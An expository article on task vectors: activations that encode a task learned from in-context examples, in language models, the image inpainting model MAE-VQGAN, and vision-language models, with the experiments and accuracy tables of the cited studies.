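# Task vectors in image models and vision-language models

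## In-context learning with images and the idea of a task vector

A task vector is an activation, or a small set of activations, that encodes the task a neural network is performing. The network forms it while processing worked examples of the task. When researchers copy it into another run of the network that lacks the examples, the network will often still perform the task. Two groups working on language models described this effect in 2023. From 2024 onwards, others looked for it in image-to-image models and in vision-language models (VLMs), which take in images and text and generate text. Researchers can use task vectors to study how a network picks up a task. The vectors are also of practical interest because examples that contain images make prompts long and take a lot of compute to process, whereas a vector is short.

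### Learning a task from examples in the prompt

In-context learning means performing a new task from examples in the input, with no change to the model's weights. For example, a competent language model continues the prompt "Q: Greece A: Athens Q: Italy A: Rome Q: France A:" with "Paris", although the prompt contains no instruction to name capitals. Each country-capital pair is a demonstration, and "France" is the query. A prompt with two demonstrations, like this one, is called 2-shot, and a prompt with none is called zero-shot. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023), LLaMA 13B, a language model from that year, produced the correct capital 17 percent of the time when given only a country and an arrow, and 86 percent of the time when demonstrations came first.

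The same task works with images. Flags of Greece and Italy replace the countries' names, the answers stay written, and the prompt ends with the French flag. Luo, Darrell and Bar (2025) built six tasks with matching text and image versions in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*. Idefics2, a VLM from 2024, named the capital for 3 percent of the image queries without any context and for 71 percent after five image demonstrations. *UniICL* (2026) traces in-context learning from GPT-3, a text-only model, to Flamingo and IDEFICS, early VLMs that accepted demonstrations mixing images and text. Some models also answer with images, which is called visual in-context learning. For example, the prompt may contain a photograph and its segmentation mask, followed by a new photograph for which the model must produce a mask.

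### One prompt on its way through the network

The language models in this work are transformers. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Choi and Sohn, 2026) divides such a model into an embedding layer, a stack of decoder layers and an output head. The France prompt passes through them in that order.

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The colon after the final "A" is a separate token. The embedding layer replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 in LLaMA 7B). Each token has its own position, and the vector at a given position after a given layer is called the hidden state there.

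Every layer updates the hidden states by adding to them. Attention heads, which work in parallel within a layer, move information between positions: a head operating at the final colon assigns a weight to each token up to that point and brings in a weighted mixture of what is stored there. A multilayer perceptron then transforms the hidden state at each position without drawing on the others. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the update at the last token as

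h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + m_ℓ + Σ_j a_{ℓj}

where h_ℓ is the hidden state after layer ℓ, m_ℓ is the output of the multilayer perceptron and a_{ℓj} is the output of attention head j. Because the hidden state is a running sum, researchers can isolate one head's contribution, remove it or put something else in its place.

After the last layer, the output head converts the last token's hidden state into a probability for every item in the vocabulary, and "Paris" should have the highest. In these models, a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, so the final colon is the only position with access to the whole prompt, and everything the model needs for its answer has to reach that position. A token between a query and its answer is called the delimiter token, and it was the natural place to look for a representation of the task.

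### Activation patching

The hidden state at the colon could differ reliably between capital-city prompts and antonym prompts simply because their words differ, and the network may not use the difference. Activation patching tests whether it does. Researchers run the network on one prompt and store an activation, which may be a hidden state or the output of a single head. They then run the network on a second prompt, replace the activation at the matching place with the stored one, and let the remaining layers compute as usual.

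For instance, researchers might store the hidden state at the colon in the France prompt and insert it into a run on "Q: Japan A:". If the model now answers "Tokyo", the stored state carried the task. If it answers "Paris", the state carried the answer to the old query. If the answer doesn't change, either the state did not matter or it was inserted at the wrong layer. Many experiments instead average the activation over many prompts for the same task, which reduces the influence of any one prompt's details. Some add the stored vector to the existing activation instead of replacing it.

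### Two results in language models

Hendel and colleagues patched one hidden state at one layer. The state at the last token depends on the query as well as the demonstrations, so it might already contain part of the answer. They therefore extracted the vector with a dummy query. For example, if the demonstrations pair fruits with colours (apple and red, lime and green), the prompt ends with "Plum" and an arrow, and the arrow's hidden state after layer L becomes the task vector. In a second run, the model receives only the real query, "Corn", and an arrow, and the researchers replace the arrow's state at layer L with the task vector. The later layers cannot use the demonstrations because this run contains none.

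The experiments covered seven models and 18 tasks involving letter manipulation, translation, grammar and facts. The best layer L, chosen by accuracy on a development set, was an intermediate one in every model. Patching kept about 80 to 90 percent of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning, while the query alone reached 10 to 20 percent. Results varied widely across tasks and models. On naming capital cities, LLaMA 13B scored 84 percent with patching and 86 percent with demonstrations. On naming the previous letter of the alphabet, it scored 34 percent with patching and 50 percent with demonstrations. The smaller Pythia 2.8B translated English into Spanish with 26 percent accuracy after patching, compared with 76 percent with demonstrations.

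In a further test, the model received demonstrations of one task and a task vector from another, for example past tenses in the prompt and a vector for "-ing" forms. It followed the vector 95 percent of the time in that pairing, and 77 and 78 percent in the two others. So even with demonstrations available, the later layers relied mostly on the inserted state. But the test covered only three pairs of tasks, and all the tasks in the study were simple, with single-token answers. Hendel and colleagues also left open how the network builds and uses the vector. They took the name "task vector" from Ilharco and colleagues, who had used it in a separate technique for a direction in a model's weights.

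Todd and colleagues began with something similar. They averaged the last token's hidden state over many antonym prompts and added the average at layer 12 of GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, while it processed a new word with no demonstrations. It produced the antonym 24.3 percent of the time. They then asked which components had put the task information there. Only attention heads move information between positions, so they searched among the heads, using a procedure called causal mediation analysis: they shuffled the answers in the demonstrations so that no task was recognizable, restored one head at a time to its mean output on intact prompts, and measured how far the probability of the correct answer recovered. In GPT-J they kept the ten heads with the strongest effect, out of 448. The sum of those heads' mean outputs for a task t is the function vector,

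v_t = Σ_{(ℓ,j) ∈ A} ā^t_{ℓj}

with A the set of selected heads and ā^t_{ℓj} the mean output of head j in layer ℓ over prompts for that task. Todd and colleagues added it to the hidden state at the last token, about a third of the way up the network. Average accuracy over six tasks was as follows.

| Model and intervention | Shuffled demonstrations | No demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, none | 39.1% | 5.5% |
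| GPT-J, averaged hidden state added | 79.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-J, function vector added | 90.8% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, none | 52.3% | 8.2% |
| Llama 2 70B, function vector added | 96.5% | 83.8% |

These figures count only queries that the model answers correctly when it has ten demonstrations, so the 57.5 percent means that the vector recovers a little over half of what in-context learning achieves on these tasks. Results also vary by task here. The vector for capitals worked on 83.2 percent of prompts without demonstrations, and the one for past tenses on 19.7 percent. In the second row, the averaged state was added to the model's existing state, whereas Hendel and colleagues overwrote the existing state, so the table does not show that function vectors beat their method.

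More surprisingly, function vectors work in text that looks nothing like the original prompts. GPT-J normally continues "When you think of Netherlands," with tulips and windmills, but adding the vector for capitals makes it continue with Amsterdam.

### Two functions in place of one

Both results fit a simple picture, in which in-context learning splits into two steps. Hendel and colleagues write it as T([S, x]) = f(x; A(S)), where T is the whole transformer, S the demonstrations and x the query. Hojel, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Visual Task Vectors*, carried the same split over to images:

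z = G(x_s, y_s)  and  y_q = F(x_q | z)

The function G maps a demonstration, consisting of an input x_s and its output y_s, to the task vector z. The function F applies z to the query x_q to produce the answer y_q. The architecture does not force the network to encode the task in a single vector, because attention gives the later layers access to both the demonstrations and the query. If the network does work this way, z does not depend on the query, and F can produce the answer without the demonstrations.

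Kwon and colleagues give a probabilistic version, P(y | x, Z) = ∫ P(y | x, v) P(v | Z) dv, in which the demonstrations Z determine how likely each possible task v is. This form is useful for ambiguous prompts. For example, if the demonstrated answers are Athens, Rome and Paris, the task could be to name a country's capital or its largest city. The two tasks give different answers only for a query such as Australia, whose capital is not its largest city. Inserting one vector amounts to choosing one v instead of averaging over the possible tasks.

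*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) uses the split to test whether a task vector has formed. The test is met if accuracy with the vector and no demonstrations is close to that of in-context learning and higher than that of the zero-shot prompt. The test does not explain how G works. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the vector is a linear combination of the demonstrations, and describes the mechanism as still poorly understood. The vector z may also have separable parts. In October 2026 Horiba, Cho and Yakoh, in *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components*, split vectors from text classification tasks into a part that raises all the candidate labels and a part that favours the correct one. Reweighting the two parts usually improved accuracy, although reweighting along random directions sometimes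 did too.

### How a vision-language model takes in an image

Most VLMs contain a language model of the kind described above. In *What do vision-language models see in the context?*, dos Santos, Colombini and Avila (2025) list the usual parts: a visual encoder, a language model, and a projector that connects them. The encoder is typically a transformer that cuts the image into patches and outputs a grid of vectors, one for each patch. The language model needs a sequence of vectors in the same space as its word embeddings. As *MM1* (2024) explains, the projector has to turn the grid into a sequence and map the vectors into that space. The Greek flag then occupies a run of positions in the prompt, as a phrase would, and attention heads can read from it.

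Joining an encoder to an already trained language model is called late fusion. LLaVA-v1.5 and Idefics2, which appear often in research on task vectors, are late-fusion models. In early fusion, a single network trains on images and text together from the start. Mantis-Fuyu is an example, and its only "encoder" is a linear projection of the raw image patches. The language model in a late-fusion model may already form task vectors from text before the encoder is added, so any task vector shared between text and images could come from that earlier training. Luo and colleagues tested both designs partly for this reason.

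A VLM's ability to learn from demonstrations depends heavily on its training data. Two common types are captioned images, which pair a single picture with a short description, and interleaved documents, such as web pages with several images among their paragraphs. Interleaved documents are structured roughly like few-shot prompts. *MM1* varied the mixture and found that average 8-shot performance stayed above 61 percent when at least half the image data was interleaved, but fell to 45 percent without interleaved data. Zero-shot performance instead rose with the share of captioned images, from 25.8 to 39.3 percent. *Multimodal C4* (2023) and *OmniCorpus* (2024), two collections of interleaved documents, also report that such data improves in-context learning.

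dos Santos and colleagues found the same divide among seven finished models captioning images. Models trained on interleaved data generally held steady or improved with more demonstrations, while those trained on captioned pairs declined. LLaVA-v1.5 fell to a score of zero at eight demonstrations. But when the researchers blacked out the demonstration images and kept the captions, most models did about as well as before. That suggests the models were learning from the text. The test is somewhat lopsided, however, because the demonstrations were images chosen for their resemblance to the query image, and their captions alone already gave away much of the answer.

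### What images make harder

A written demonstration names the input directly, as in "Greece, Athens". If the demonstration shows the Greek flag instead, the model must recognize the flag before the pair offers much evidence that the task concerns capitals. Luo and colleagues suspect that this extra step makes task representations from images noisier.

In *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?*, Wang and Li (2026) show in a controlled comparison that models learn less from demonstrations when the input is an image rather than text. The models had to name the odd one out in a group of coloured shapes, presented either as a picture or as a sentence, and only the demonstrations revealed whether colour or shape was the relevant feature. Without demonstrations, Qwen2.5-VL-7B did slightly better on the pictures, at 45.2 percent against 38.8. With four demonstrations, it reached 88.4 percent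 on the sentences but only 63.6 on the pictures. The gap was about four points in the 32-billion-parameter version, so size appears to help. Wang and Li argue that the models connect answers to the right objects within the demonstrations but fail to transfer the rule to the query. In terms of the split above, something like G partly succeeds, but its result does not reliably reach F.

Researchers still disagree about how much VLMs learn from the images in their demonstrations. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) cites several studies that attribute apparent gains to text, prompt format, or shortcuts such as copying and majority voting. A task vector extracted from image demonstrations can capture only what the model has learned from them.

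Images also take more tokens than words. "Greece" is one or two tokens, while an image can take from dozens to a few thousand, so a prompt with many image demonstrations soon requires a lot of computation or exceeds the model's context limit.

Task vectors are harder to locate in models that produce images. Hendel and Todd could both look at the last token of a text prompt. An image model such as MAE-VQGAN, which fills in the missing quarter of a grid of pictures, does not process its tokens one after another, and no position in the grid corresponds to the final colon of a text prompt. Hojel and colleagues point out that several tokens might hold task information at once, which greatly enlarges the search.

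## Finding task vectors in an image-only model

Hojel and colleagues (2024) studied one image model, MAE-VQGAN. Its prompts have no final colon to inspect, so the researchers had to search the whole network. They averaged the output of every attention head over many prompts for the same task, measured how strongly each average depended on the task, and learned by trial and error which averages to insert into a run without demonstrations.

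### Tasks as holes in a picture

*Visual Prompting via Image Inpainting* (Bar, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2022) introduced MAE-VQGAN, a model that does inpainting, or filling in missing parts of pictures. To give the model a task, a user arranges images in a two-by-two grid. The top row holds the demonstration, for example a photograph of a dog and a mask that marks the dog in white on black. The query photograph goes in the bottom left cell, and the bottom right cell is left empty for the model to fill. The most plausible completion is the query's mask. This format can express any task whose input and output are both images, such as segmentation, colorization or edge detection.

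A model will complete the grid this way only if it has learned from similar pictures, and ordinary photographs do not look like grids. Bar and colleagues therefore collected 88,645 figures from computer vision papers, which often show photographs beside their masks, outlines or restyled versions. In a sample of 100 figures, 84 were grids. They trained the model to predict randomly hidden patches in crops of these figures, without labels or task descriptions.

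Training data made a large difference. Segmentation is usually scored by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the area covered by either, averaged over the test set. MAE-VQGAN scored 0.272 after training on the figures. The same architecture scored 0.053 after training on ImageNet, a collection of ordinary photographs, while copying the demonstration's mask scored 0.149. Specialized systems trained on thousands of labelled masks scored between 0.51 and 0.71. MAE-VQGAN is therefore mediocre at segmentation, but it can also do many other things. Bar and colleagues wrote that they had no good answer to why the approach works as well as it does.

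The model has two components. The first, a masked autoencoder (MAE), is a transformer with an encoder and a decoder. The grid measures 224 by 224 pixels and each patch 16 by 16, so every cell contains 49 patches. The encoder processes only the visible patches, along with one extra token, called CLS, that corresponds to no part of the image. The decoder receives the encoder's output and a placeholder, the mask token, for each missing patch. For each placeholder i it computes a probability over a fixed vocabulary of visual tokens, which are codes for small pieces of image, and the model picks the most probable one:

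ẑ_i = argmax p(z_i | x, m)

where x is the grid and m marks the missing region. The second component, VQGAN, turns the chosen codes into pixels. The model predicts all 49 codes of the empty cell at once.

### Averaging and scoring the activations

Hojel and colleagues used a version of MAE-VQGAN trained on both the figures and ImageNet. It has 24 encoder layers and eight decoder layers, each with 16 attention heads. They built four tasks from Pascal-5i, a set of photographs with object masks that comes in four splits. The tasks were segmentation, brightening a photograph whose pixel values had been halved, restoring colour to a greyscale photograph, and filling in a blanked-out square.

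The first step is to run the model on 100 one-shot prompts for each task and store every head's output at every token. A position i = (l, m, k) stands for layer l, head m and token k. For task j, the mean activation at that position is

μ_{i,j} = E[h^i_{task j}]

where h^i is the head's output, a vector of d numbers. The average keeps what the prompts have in common, which includes the task but also the grid layout and the typical colours of the output.

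The second step scores each position by comparing how much its activation varies between tasks with how much it varies within one:

ρ(i) = Σ_e Var(h^i_all[e]) / [ (1/n) Σ_j Σ_e Var(h^i_{task j}[e]) ]

Here e runs over the d numbers in the vector, n is the number of tasks, and h^i_all pools the prompts from all tasks. A head scores high if it produces almost the same output for every segmentation prompt and a clearly different one for every colorization prompt. A head that responds to whether the photograph shows a dog or a bus scores low, because its output varies as much within a task as between tasks.

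The published scores do not quite match this formula. The numerator is the total variance, which includes the within-task variance. If every task has the same number of prompts, ρ equals 1 plus the ratio of between-task to within-task variance, so it cannot fall below 1. The scores in the study range from 0.02 to 2.17, so the calculation probably used only the between-task variance in the numerator. The ranking of positions would be the same either way.

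High-scoring heads separate the tasks. The outputs of the top head, in layer 26, had a silhouette score of 0.36 when grouped by task. This measure runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when points lie closer to their own group than to the nearest other group. The lowest-scoring head's outputs had a silhouette score of −0.05, so they were not grouped by task.

However, a high score does not show that the network uses the activation to choose a task. Segmentation outputs are black and white while colorization outputs are colourful, so a head that only tracked colour would also score well. When Hojel and colleagues patched the highest-scoring positions, segmentation fell to 0.150, less than half the one-shot result, and the error on dark photographs rose to about seven times the one-shot error. They suspect that the model also needs patches at positions with other functions, such as encoding the layout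 of the grid. They therefore use the score mainly to build intuition, and their final method does not use it to choose positions.

### Learning where to patch

In a patched run, the model receives only the query, in the bottom left cell. The encoder processes the query's 49 patches and the CLS token, and the decoder also gets 49 mask tokens for the output cell. Neither gets any tokens for the top row. The researchers overwrite the head's output at selected positions with the mean activation for the task.

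Trying every selection is impossible. Even if each head is patched at either all its tokens or none, 32 layers of 16 heads give 2^512 subsets, or about 10^154. Patching each token separately would require 50 on-off choices per encoder head and 99 per decoder head, almost 32,000 in all. The scores in the second step tended to be similar within a cell of the grid, so Hojel and colleagues put the tokens into three groups: the CLS token, the query patches and the mask tokens. The encoder has no mask tokens, so this grouping leaves 768 choices in the encoder and 384 in the decoder, which is still 2^1152 combinations.

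Todd and colleagues had avoided this problem in language models by testing heads one at a time. But two heads might have little effect separately and a large effect together, and a test of single heads would miss them. Hojel and colleagues wanted to select positions jointly, so they gave each group of positions a random switch. Switch α_i is on with probability σ(θ_i) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ_i)), a so-called Bernoulli variable, and the search adjusts the number θ_i. All the θ_i start at −1, which makes the probability 0.27, so about 310 of the 1,152 groups are patched in a typical first draw. The goal is to minimize the expected loss

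L(θ) = Σ_z p_θ(z) L(z)

where z is one combination of switches, p_θ(z) is the probability of drawing it, and L(z) measures how far the patched model's output is from the correct image.

Ordinary training would nudge each switch slightly and see how the loss responds, but a switch is either on or off. The probability of drawing a given combination does change smoothly with θ, and an algorithm called REINFORCE makes use of this. Because ∇p = p ∇log p, the gradient becomes

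∇L(θ) = Σ_z L(z) ∇p_θ(z) = Σ_z p_θ(z) L(z) ∇log p_θ(z) = E[ L(z) ∇log p_θ(z) ]

The last expression is an average over random draws, so the researchers can estimate it by drawing some combinations, running the model with each and averaging the results. They don't need to differentiate through the network.

For a single switch, the derivative of log p_θ(z) with respect to θ_i is α_i − σ(θ_i). Suppose a switch is on half the time, and the loss is 0.4 when it is on and 0.6 when it is off. The gradient estimate averages 0.4 × 0.5 and 0.6 × (−0.5), which gives −0.05. Because the gradient is negative, gradient descent raises θ_i, and the switch will be on more often. With more than a thousand switches changing at once, a single draw gives a very noisy estimate for each switch, which is why the method needs so many runs.

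In each step, Hojel and colleagues drew 32 combinations for each of ten training images and ran the model 320 times. Over 600 steps, that makes 192,000 runs, plus periodic checks on held-out images to select the best version. The search doesn't change the model's weights. They ran it separately for each task and also in a multi-task form, which uses the same positions for all tasks but inserts different vectors for each.

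### Results against one-shot prompting

The table gives averages over the four splits, with 1,000 prompt-query pairs sampled from each. The segmentation column gives mIoU (higher is better), and the other columns give the mean squared error of the decoded pixels (lower is better).

| Method | Segmentation | Low light | Colorization | Inpainting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot prompting | 0.338 | 0.685 | 0.618 | 0.550 |
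| Task vectors, positions chosen per task | 0.353 | 0.458 | 0.453 | 0.480 |
| Task vectors, shared positions | 0.325 | 0.492 | 0.502 | 0.558 |
| Greedy search, per task | 0.320 | 0.600 | 0.555 | 0.580 |
| Greedy search, shared positions | 0.323 | 0.515 | 0.568 | 0.605 |
| Causal mediation analysis, per task | 0.230 | 0.825 | 0.895 | 1.750 |
| Greedy search in random layers | 0.090 | 1.825 | 0.568 | 0.875 |
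| Highest-scoring positions | 0.150 | 4.875 | 4.250 | 3.900 |
| Random positions | 0.170 | 3.000 | 3.025 | 2.350 |

With positions chosen for each task, the patched model did better than one-shot prompting on all four tasks, even though its input contained no demonstration. Patching the same number of random positions gave far worse results than patching the chosen ones.

The improvement in segmentation, 0.015, is too small to mean much, since the standard deviation across splits is about 0.03. Two splits improved by 0.03 and two did not change. The improvement also appeared only when the search chose individual tokens, which gave a score of 0.353. With the three groups, the score was 0.338, the same as for one-shot prompting. The per-task row shows the better of the two results for each task, which is the token-level result for segmentation and colorization and the grouped result for the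 other two. (The assignments are reversed in the study's text, but its tables are clear.) The improvements on the other three tasks are larger and appear in every split. With shared positions, low light and colorization still improved, while segmentation and inpainting were slightly worse than with one-shot prompting.

The comparison also favours the inserted vectors. They are averages over 100 prompts, and the search had chosen their positions using ten images with known answers, whereas the model had only one demonstration in the one-shot runs. One demonstration can leave a task ambiguous. For example, it may not show how much to brighten a dark photograph, and Hojel and colleagues think this is why the original model sometimes produced overly bright colours. Averaging over many prompts removes this ambiguity. So the results show that inserted activations can replace the demonstration,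 but not that the model extracts more from one demonstration than its one-shot output suggests.

The greedy search is the closest competitor. It ranks layers by the score from the second step, tries 100 random selections within the top 17 layers, and then flips one choice at a time, keeping the changes that help. It came close to one-shot prompting on segmentation and did better on two other tasks. When the researchers ran it in randomly chosen layers, it mostly failed, but it still reached 0.568 on colorization, better than one-shot prompting. One-shot prompting is apparently not hard to beat on colorization, so the improvement there is weaker evidence than its size suggests.

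Causal mediation analysis, which Todd and colleagues had used to select heads, did worse than one-shot prompting on every task. This fits the idea that positions matter in combination. But the comparison used only the top 25 percent of activations for patching, and a different cut-off might have worked better.

Hojel and colleagues also tested the patched model with the demonstration restored. The inpainting error fell further, from 0.480 to 0.454, but the other three results got slightly worse, so the demonstration helped the patched model little on these tasks. In a small test on x-ray images, which look nothing like the photographs used to find the vectors, the patched model still filled in gaps and brightened dark images. The results were somewhat blurry, and the researchers judged them only by eye.

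Leaving out the top row reduces the computation for each query by 22.5 percent, but the search requires 192,000 patched runs. If each takes 77.5 percent as much computation as a one-shot run, the search uses as much computation as is saved on about 660,000 queries. The saving is therefore worthwhile only for a task that someone runs very often, and the experiment is more valuable as evidence about how the model works.

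### How the task is spread through the network

In the language models of the previous section, one hidden state or about ten heads could carry a task. Hojel and colleagues tested whether MAE-VQGAN also keeps the task in one place by repeating the segmentation search with patches allowed only in the encoder or only in the decoder.

| Where patches are allowed | Split 0 | Split 1 | Split 2 | Split 3 |
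|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder only | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Decoder only | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Both, as printed in this comparison | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Both, per-task figures from the main results | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

The study labels the third row "task-specific", but the row's numbers are identical to the multi-task results elsewhere in the study. The fourth row contains the per-task results. The encoder's apparent contribution depends on which row is used, because adding the encoder to the decoder raises the average by 0.015 in the third row and by about 0.04 in the fourth.

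Either way, the decoder contributes most of the effect. Hojel and colleagues conclude that task vectors in vision are distributed throughout the encoder and decoder, unlike those in language models. The encoder's contribution looks modest in these figures, but it was larger with the greedy search, where the average was 0.26 for the decoder alone and 0.32 for both. The decoder may matter more partly because only it contains the mask tokens, from which the model produces its answer.

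The task is also tied to particular tokens within a head. When the search had to patch a head at all of its tokens or none, segmentation dropped to about 0.245 and the errors on the other tasks rose to between 0.86 and 0.94, worse than with one-shot prompting. Many heads therefore seem to help with the task at some tokens and handle the query's content at others, so overwriting the whole head destroys both.

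### The same search in a language model

The distributed pattern could come from the search method, since earlier studies of language models looked only at the last token. Hojel and colleagues did not test this directly, but they applied their search to Llama 2 7B, a language model from 2023, on three of the tasks that Todd and colleagues used. The table gives the percentage of queries for which the model's top answer was correct.

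| Prompt and intervention | Landmark to country | Present to past tense | Country to capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 0.0 | 8.4 | 4.7 |
| Ten demonstrations | 88.0 | 96.7 | 95.1 |
| No demonstrations, heads from causal mediation | 69.1 | 88.0 | 82.5 |
| No demonstrations, heads from REINFORCE | 86.3 | 98.3 | 95.2 |

The learned selection was 10 to 17 percentage points better than the one from causal mediation, and it performed about as well as prompting with ten demonstrations while using 92.5 percent less computation. So the method also works in language models, and choosing positions jointly appears to help there too. But the test covered only three simple tasks, so it is more of a check than a thorough comparison.

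### Other models that learn from example images

MAE-VQGAN dates from 2022, and several later models also take pairs of example images: Painter, which treats many vision tasks as predicting one image from others; SegGPT, a related model for segmentation; and large vision models, which generate images as a sequence of tokens. No comparable patching study of these models seems to have appeared, so the evidence for task vectors in purely visual models still comes from one network. The large vision models would be particularly useful to test because they process tokens in order, as language models do. Researchers could check whether information about the task again concentrates at the last token before the answer.

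In the nearest work, *What You Show Is Not What You Get*, Hu and Sucholutsky (2026) studied cases in which SegGPT departs from its demonstration. For example, the demonstration marks only a face, but SegGPT marks the whole person in the query. They collected 1,085 such cases from 38 tasks and trained simple classifiers called linear probes on the final-layer activations. The probes could usually distinguish the requested part from the rest of the object, even though SegGPT's output did not. Their average score was 0.926, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

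A second probe tested whether the activations also contain the request. Hu and Sucholutsky kept the photographs the same and changed only which part the demonstration marked. When a region was the requested one, the probe's estimate that it was the target rose by 0.184 on average, and by 0.302 in cases where the model went on to mark too much. In those cases, information about the task had reached the last layer without fully controlling the output. A method that only checks whether activations differ between tasks, like the score in the second step above, would count these cases as successes even though the output is wrong.

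SegGPT also followed unusual colour instructions poorly, even though its training had varied the label colours at random to make it rely on the demonstrations. When the demonstration showed a person in white and everything else in a colour such as purple, the model left most of the query's background black. At most 6.3 percent of the pixels of a dog in the background took the requested colour. Hu and Sucholutsky argue that demonstrations assign roles and colours to kinds of region the model already recognizes, and that preferences from training affect the result.

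If that is also true of MAE-VQGAN, its task vectors may select a familiar task instead of describing a new one. The published experiments don't show which is the case. Segmentation, colorization, brightening and inpainting are common subjects of computer vision papers, so figures showing them were probably in the training data. A fairer test of learning would use a task that no paper illustrates, such as recoloring particular objects in an arbitrary way.

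### Combining examples at the input

Most recent work on MAE-VQGAN tries to improve the demonstration in the top row of the input grid rather than change the model's activations. The grid has a fixed size, so adding examples makes each one smaller. Bar and colleagues found that segmentation improved as they added up to eight examples, but small images lose detail. The alternative is to run the model once for each example and combine the outputs, so the running time grows in proportion to the number of examples.

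*Embracing Collaboration Over Competition* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) instead merges several examples into one. Its module, Condenser, retrieves up to 32 example pairs that resemble the query. For each patch of the query, it compares the patches at the same location in all the examples and mixes them, giving more weight to the relevant ones. The resulting single image and label replace the demonstration. MAE-VQGAN stays frozen, and its prediction errors train the module.

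With 16 examples, Condenser reached an mIoU of 0.466 on Pascal-5i, compared with 0.276 for one random example. It took 67 milliseconds per query, while running the model separately for each example took 990. When Wang and colleagues averaged the 16 examples at the input instead of weighting them, the score fell to 0.172, lower than with one random example. Averaging works better inside the network, where Hojel and colleagues averaged 100 prompts and still got a usable task vector. This may be because averaging patches at the input blurs different objects together, whereas some activations deeper in the network depend more on the task than on the objects.

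The segmentation scores from the two studies are not directly comparable. Their one-shot baselines differ (0.276 and 0.338), and Condenser was trained on 2,086 to 5,883 labelled samples per split, while the task vectors used 100 prompts and ten search images. But Condenser reached 0.441 with only one retrieved example, so the same frozen network can evidently segment much better than it does with one-shot prompting. A task vector that matches one-shot prompting therefore recovers only part of the network's segmentation ability.

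Other methods change the input in different ways. *E-InMeMo* (2025) trains small alterations to the pixels of a single example pair, and *PANICL* (2025) also aims to make the model less dependent on one example. In 2026, *Enhancing Visual In-Context Learning by Multi-Faceted Fusion* used Condenser to make several merged examples from different groups of candidates and trained an extended version of MAE-VQGAN to combine them. *PromptHub* (2026) also merges several examples but keeps the original model frozen. Condenser and *E-InMeMo* retrieve examples for every new query, whereas a task vector is computed once per task. The merged examples can therefore adapt to the query, unlike a fixed vector, but they don't show where the network represents the task.

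## Moving a task vector from text examples to image queries

MAE-VQGAN works only with images, so it cannot be used to test whether a network represents a task the same way when the examples are written. A VLM accepts the same task in either form. Luo and colleagues therefore had a model form a task vector from written examples, then inserted that vector while the model processed an image, a method they call cross-modal patching. If the vector encoded something specific to text, it should be of little use for the image query. *Task Vectors are Cross-Modal* (Luo, Darrell and Bar) first described the method in October 2024. The figures below come from the version that Luo and colleagues presented at ICML, a machine learning conference, in July 2025.

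### From written pairs to a flag

In the task of naming capitals, for example, the model receives only text in the first run. The prompt contains five pairs, such as Greece and Athens or Italy and Rome, with "Q:" before each country and "A:" before each capital. The researchers store the hidden state at the last delimiter token, the colon between the last country and its capital. This state can reflect the earlier pairs and the last country, but not the last capital.

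In the second run, the model receives the French flag in the place of the question, followed by "A:". The prompt contains no demonstrations and no instruction. At layer l, the layer from which the stored state came, the researchers overwrite the state at the final colon with the stored one. If the transfer works, the next token is "Paris". In symbols,

h^t_{l,txt} = f(p^t_txt)  and  y_img = f_patch(x_img | h^t_{l,txt})

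where f is the model, p^t_txt the written demonstrations of task t, h^t_{l,txt} the stored state, x_img the image query and y_img the answer.

Overwriting the state also erases any information about the flag that had reached the colon by layer l. To answer "Paris", the later layers have to get the country's identity from the image positions and then apply the task to it.

The researchers tuned only the layer l. They tried every layer on 30 validation samples per task and kept the one with the best average accuracy over all tasks, so each model has a single patching layer. They then tested each model on 100 other queries per task and averaged the results over three random draws of the demonstrations. An answer counted as correct if its first token matched the label.

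The best layer was near the middle of the network for the two late-fusion models and somewhat later for the early-fusion model. Accuracy peaked sharply at one depth on the tasks about countries and animals, but levelled off after its peak on the two food tasks. Luo and colleagues suggest that the food tasks have few possible answers, so a state from a later layer, which is already close to a specific answer, will often still be right.

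### Six tasks and three models

The tasks had to make sense as both text and images. Luo and colleagues adapted them from the text tasks of Hendel, Todd and their colleagues, and took the images from Wikipedia, where pictures tend to show a clear, typical example of their subject.

| Task | Written demonstration | What the image shows |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | Greece, Athens | flag |
| Currency | Italy, Euro | flag |
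| Scientific name | Gray Wolf, *Canis lupus* | animal |
| Name for the young | Common Dolphin, calf | animal |
| Colour | Persimmon, orange | fruit or vegetable |
| Flavour | Strawberry, sweet | fruit or vegetable |

All six tasks require the model to recognize what is in the picture and then recall a fact about it. Even in the colour task, the correct answer is the food's typical colour, although the picture will usually show it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, generated some of the labels, and the researchers checked them by hand.

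The three models have seven or eight billion parameters. LLaVA-v1.5 builds on the language model Vicuna and Idefics2 on Mistral, while Mantis-Fuyu is the early-fusion model. Idefics2's developers optimized it to learn from image demonstrations. LLaVA-v1.5 cannot learn from them, so it has no image-demonstration results.

### Accuracy on image queries

In the table, "prompting" means the model receives the demonstrations and the image query together. All figures are accuracies averaged over the six tasks. The second row gives the score for always repeating the most common answer among the demonstrations.

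| Method | LLaVA-v1.5 | Mantis-Fuyu | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image query alone | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Most common answer | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Text demonstrations, prompting | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Text demonstrations, patching | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Image demonstrations, prompting | – | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Image demonstrations, patching | – | 0.20 | 0.31 |

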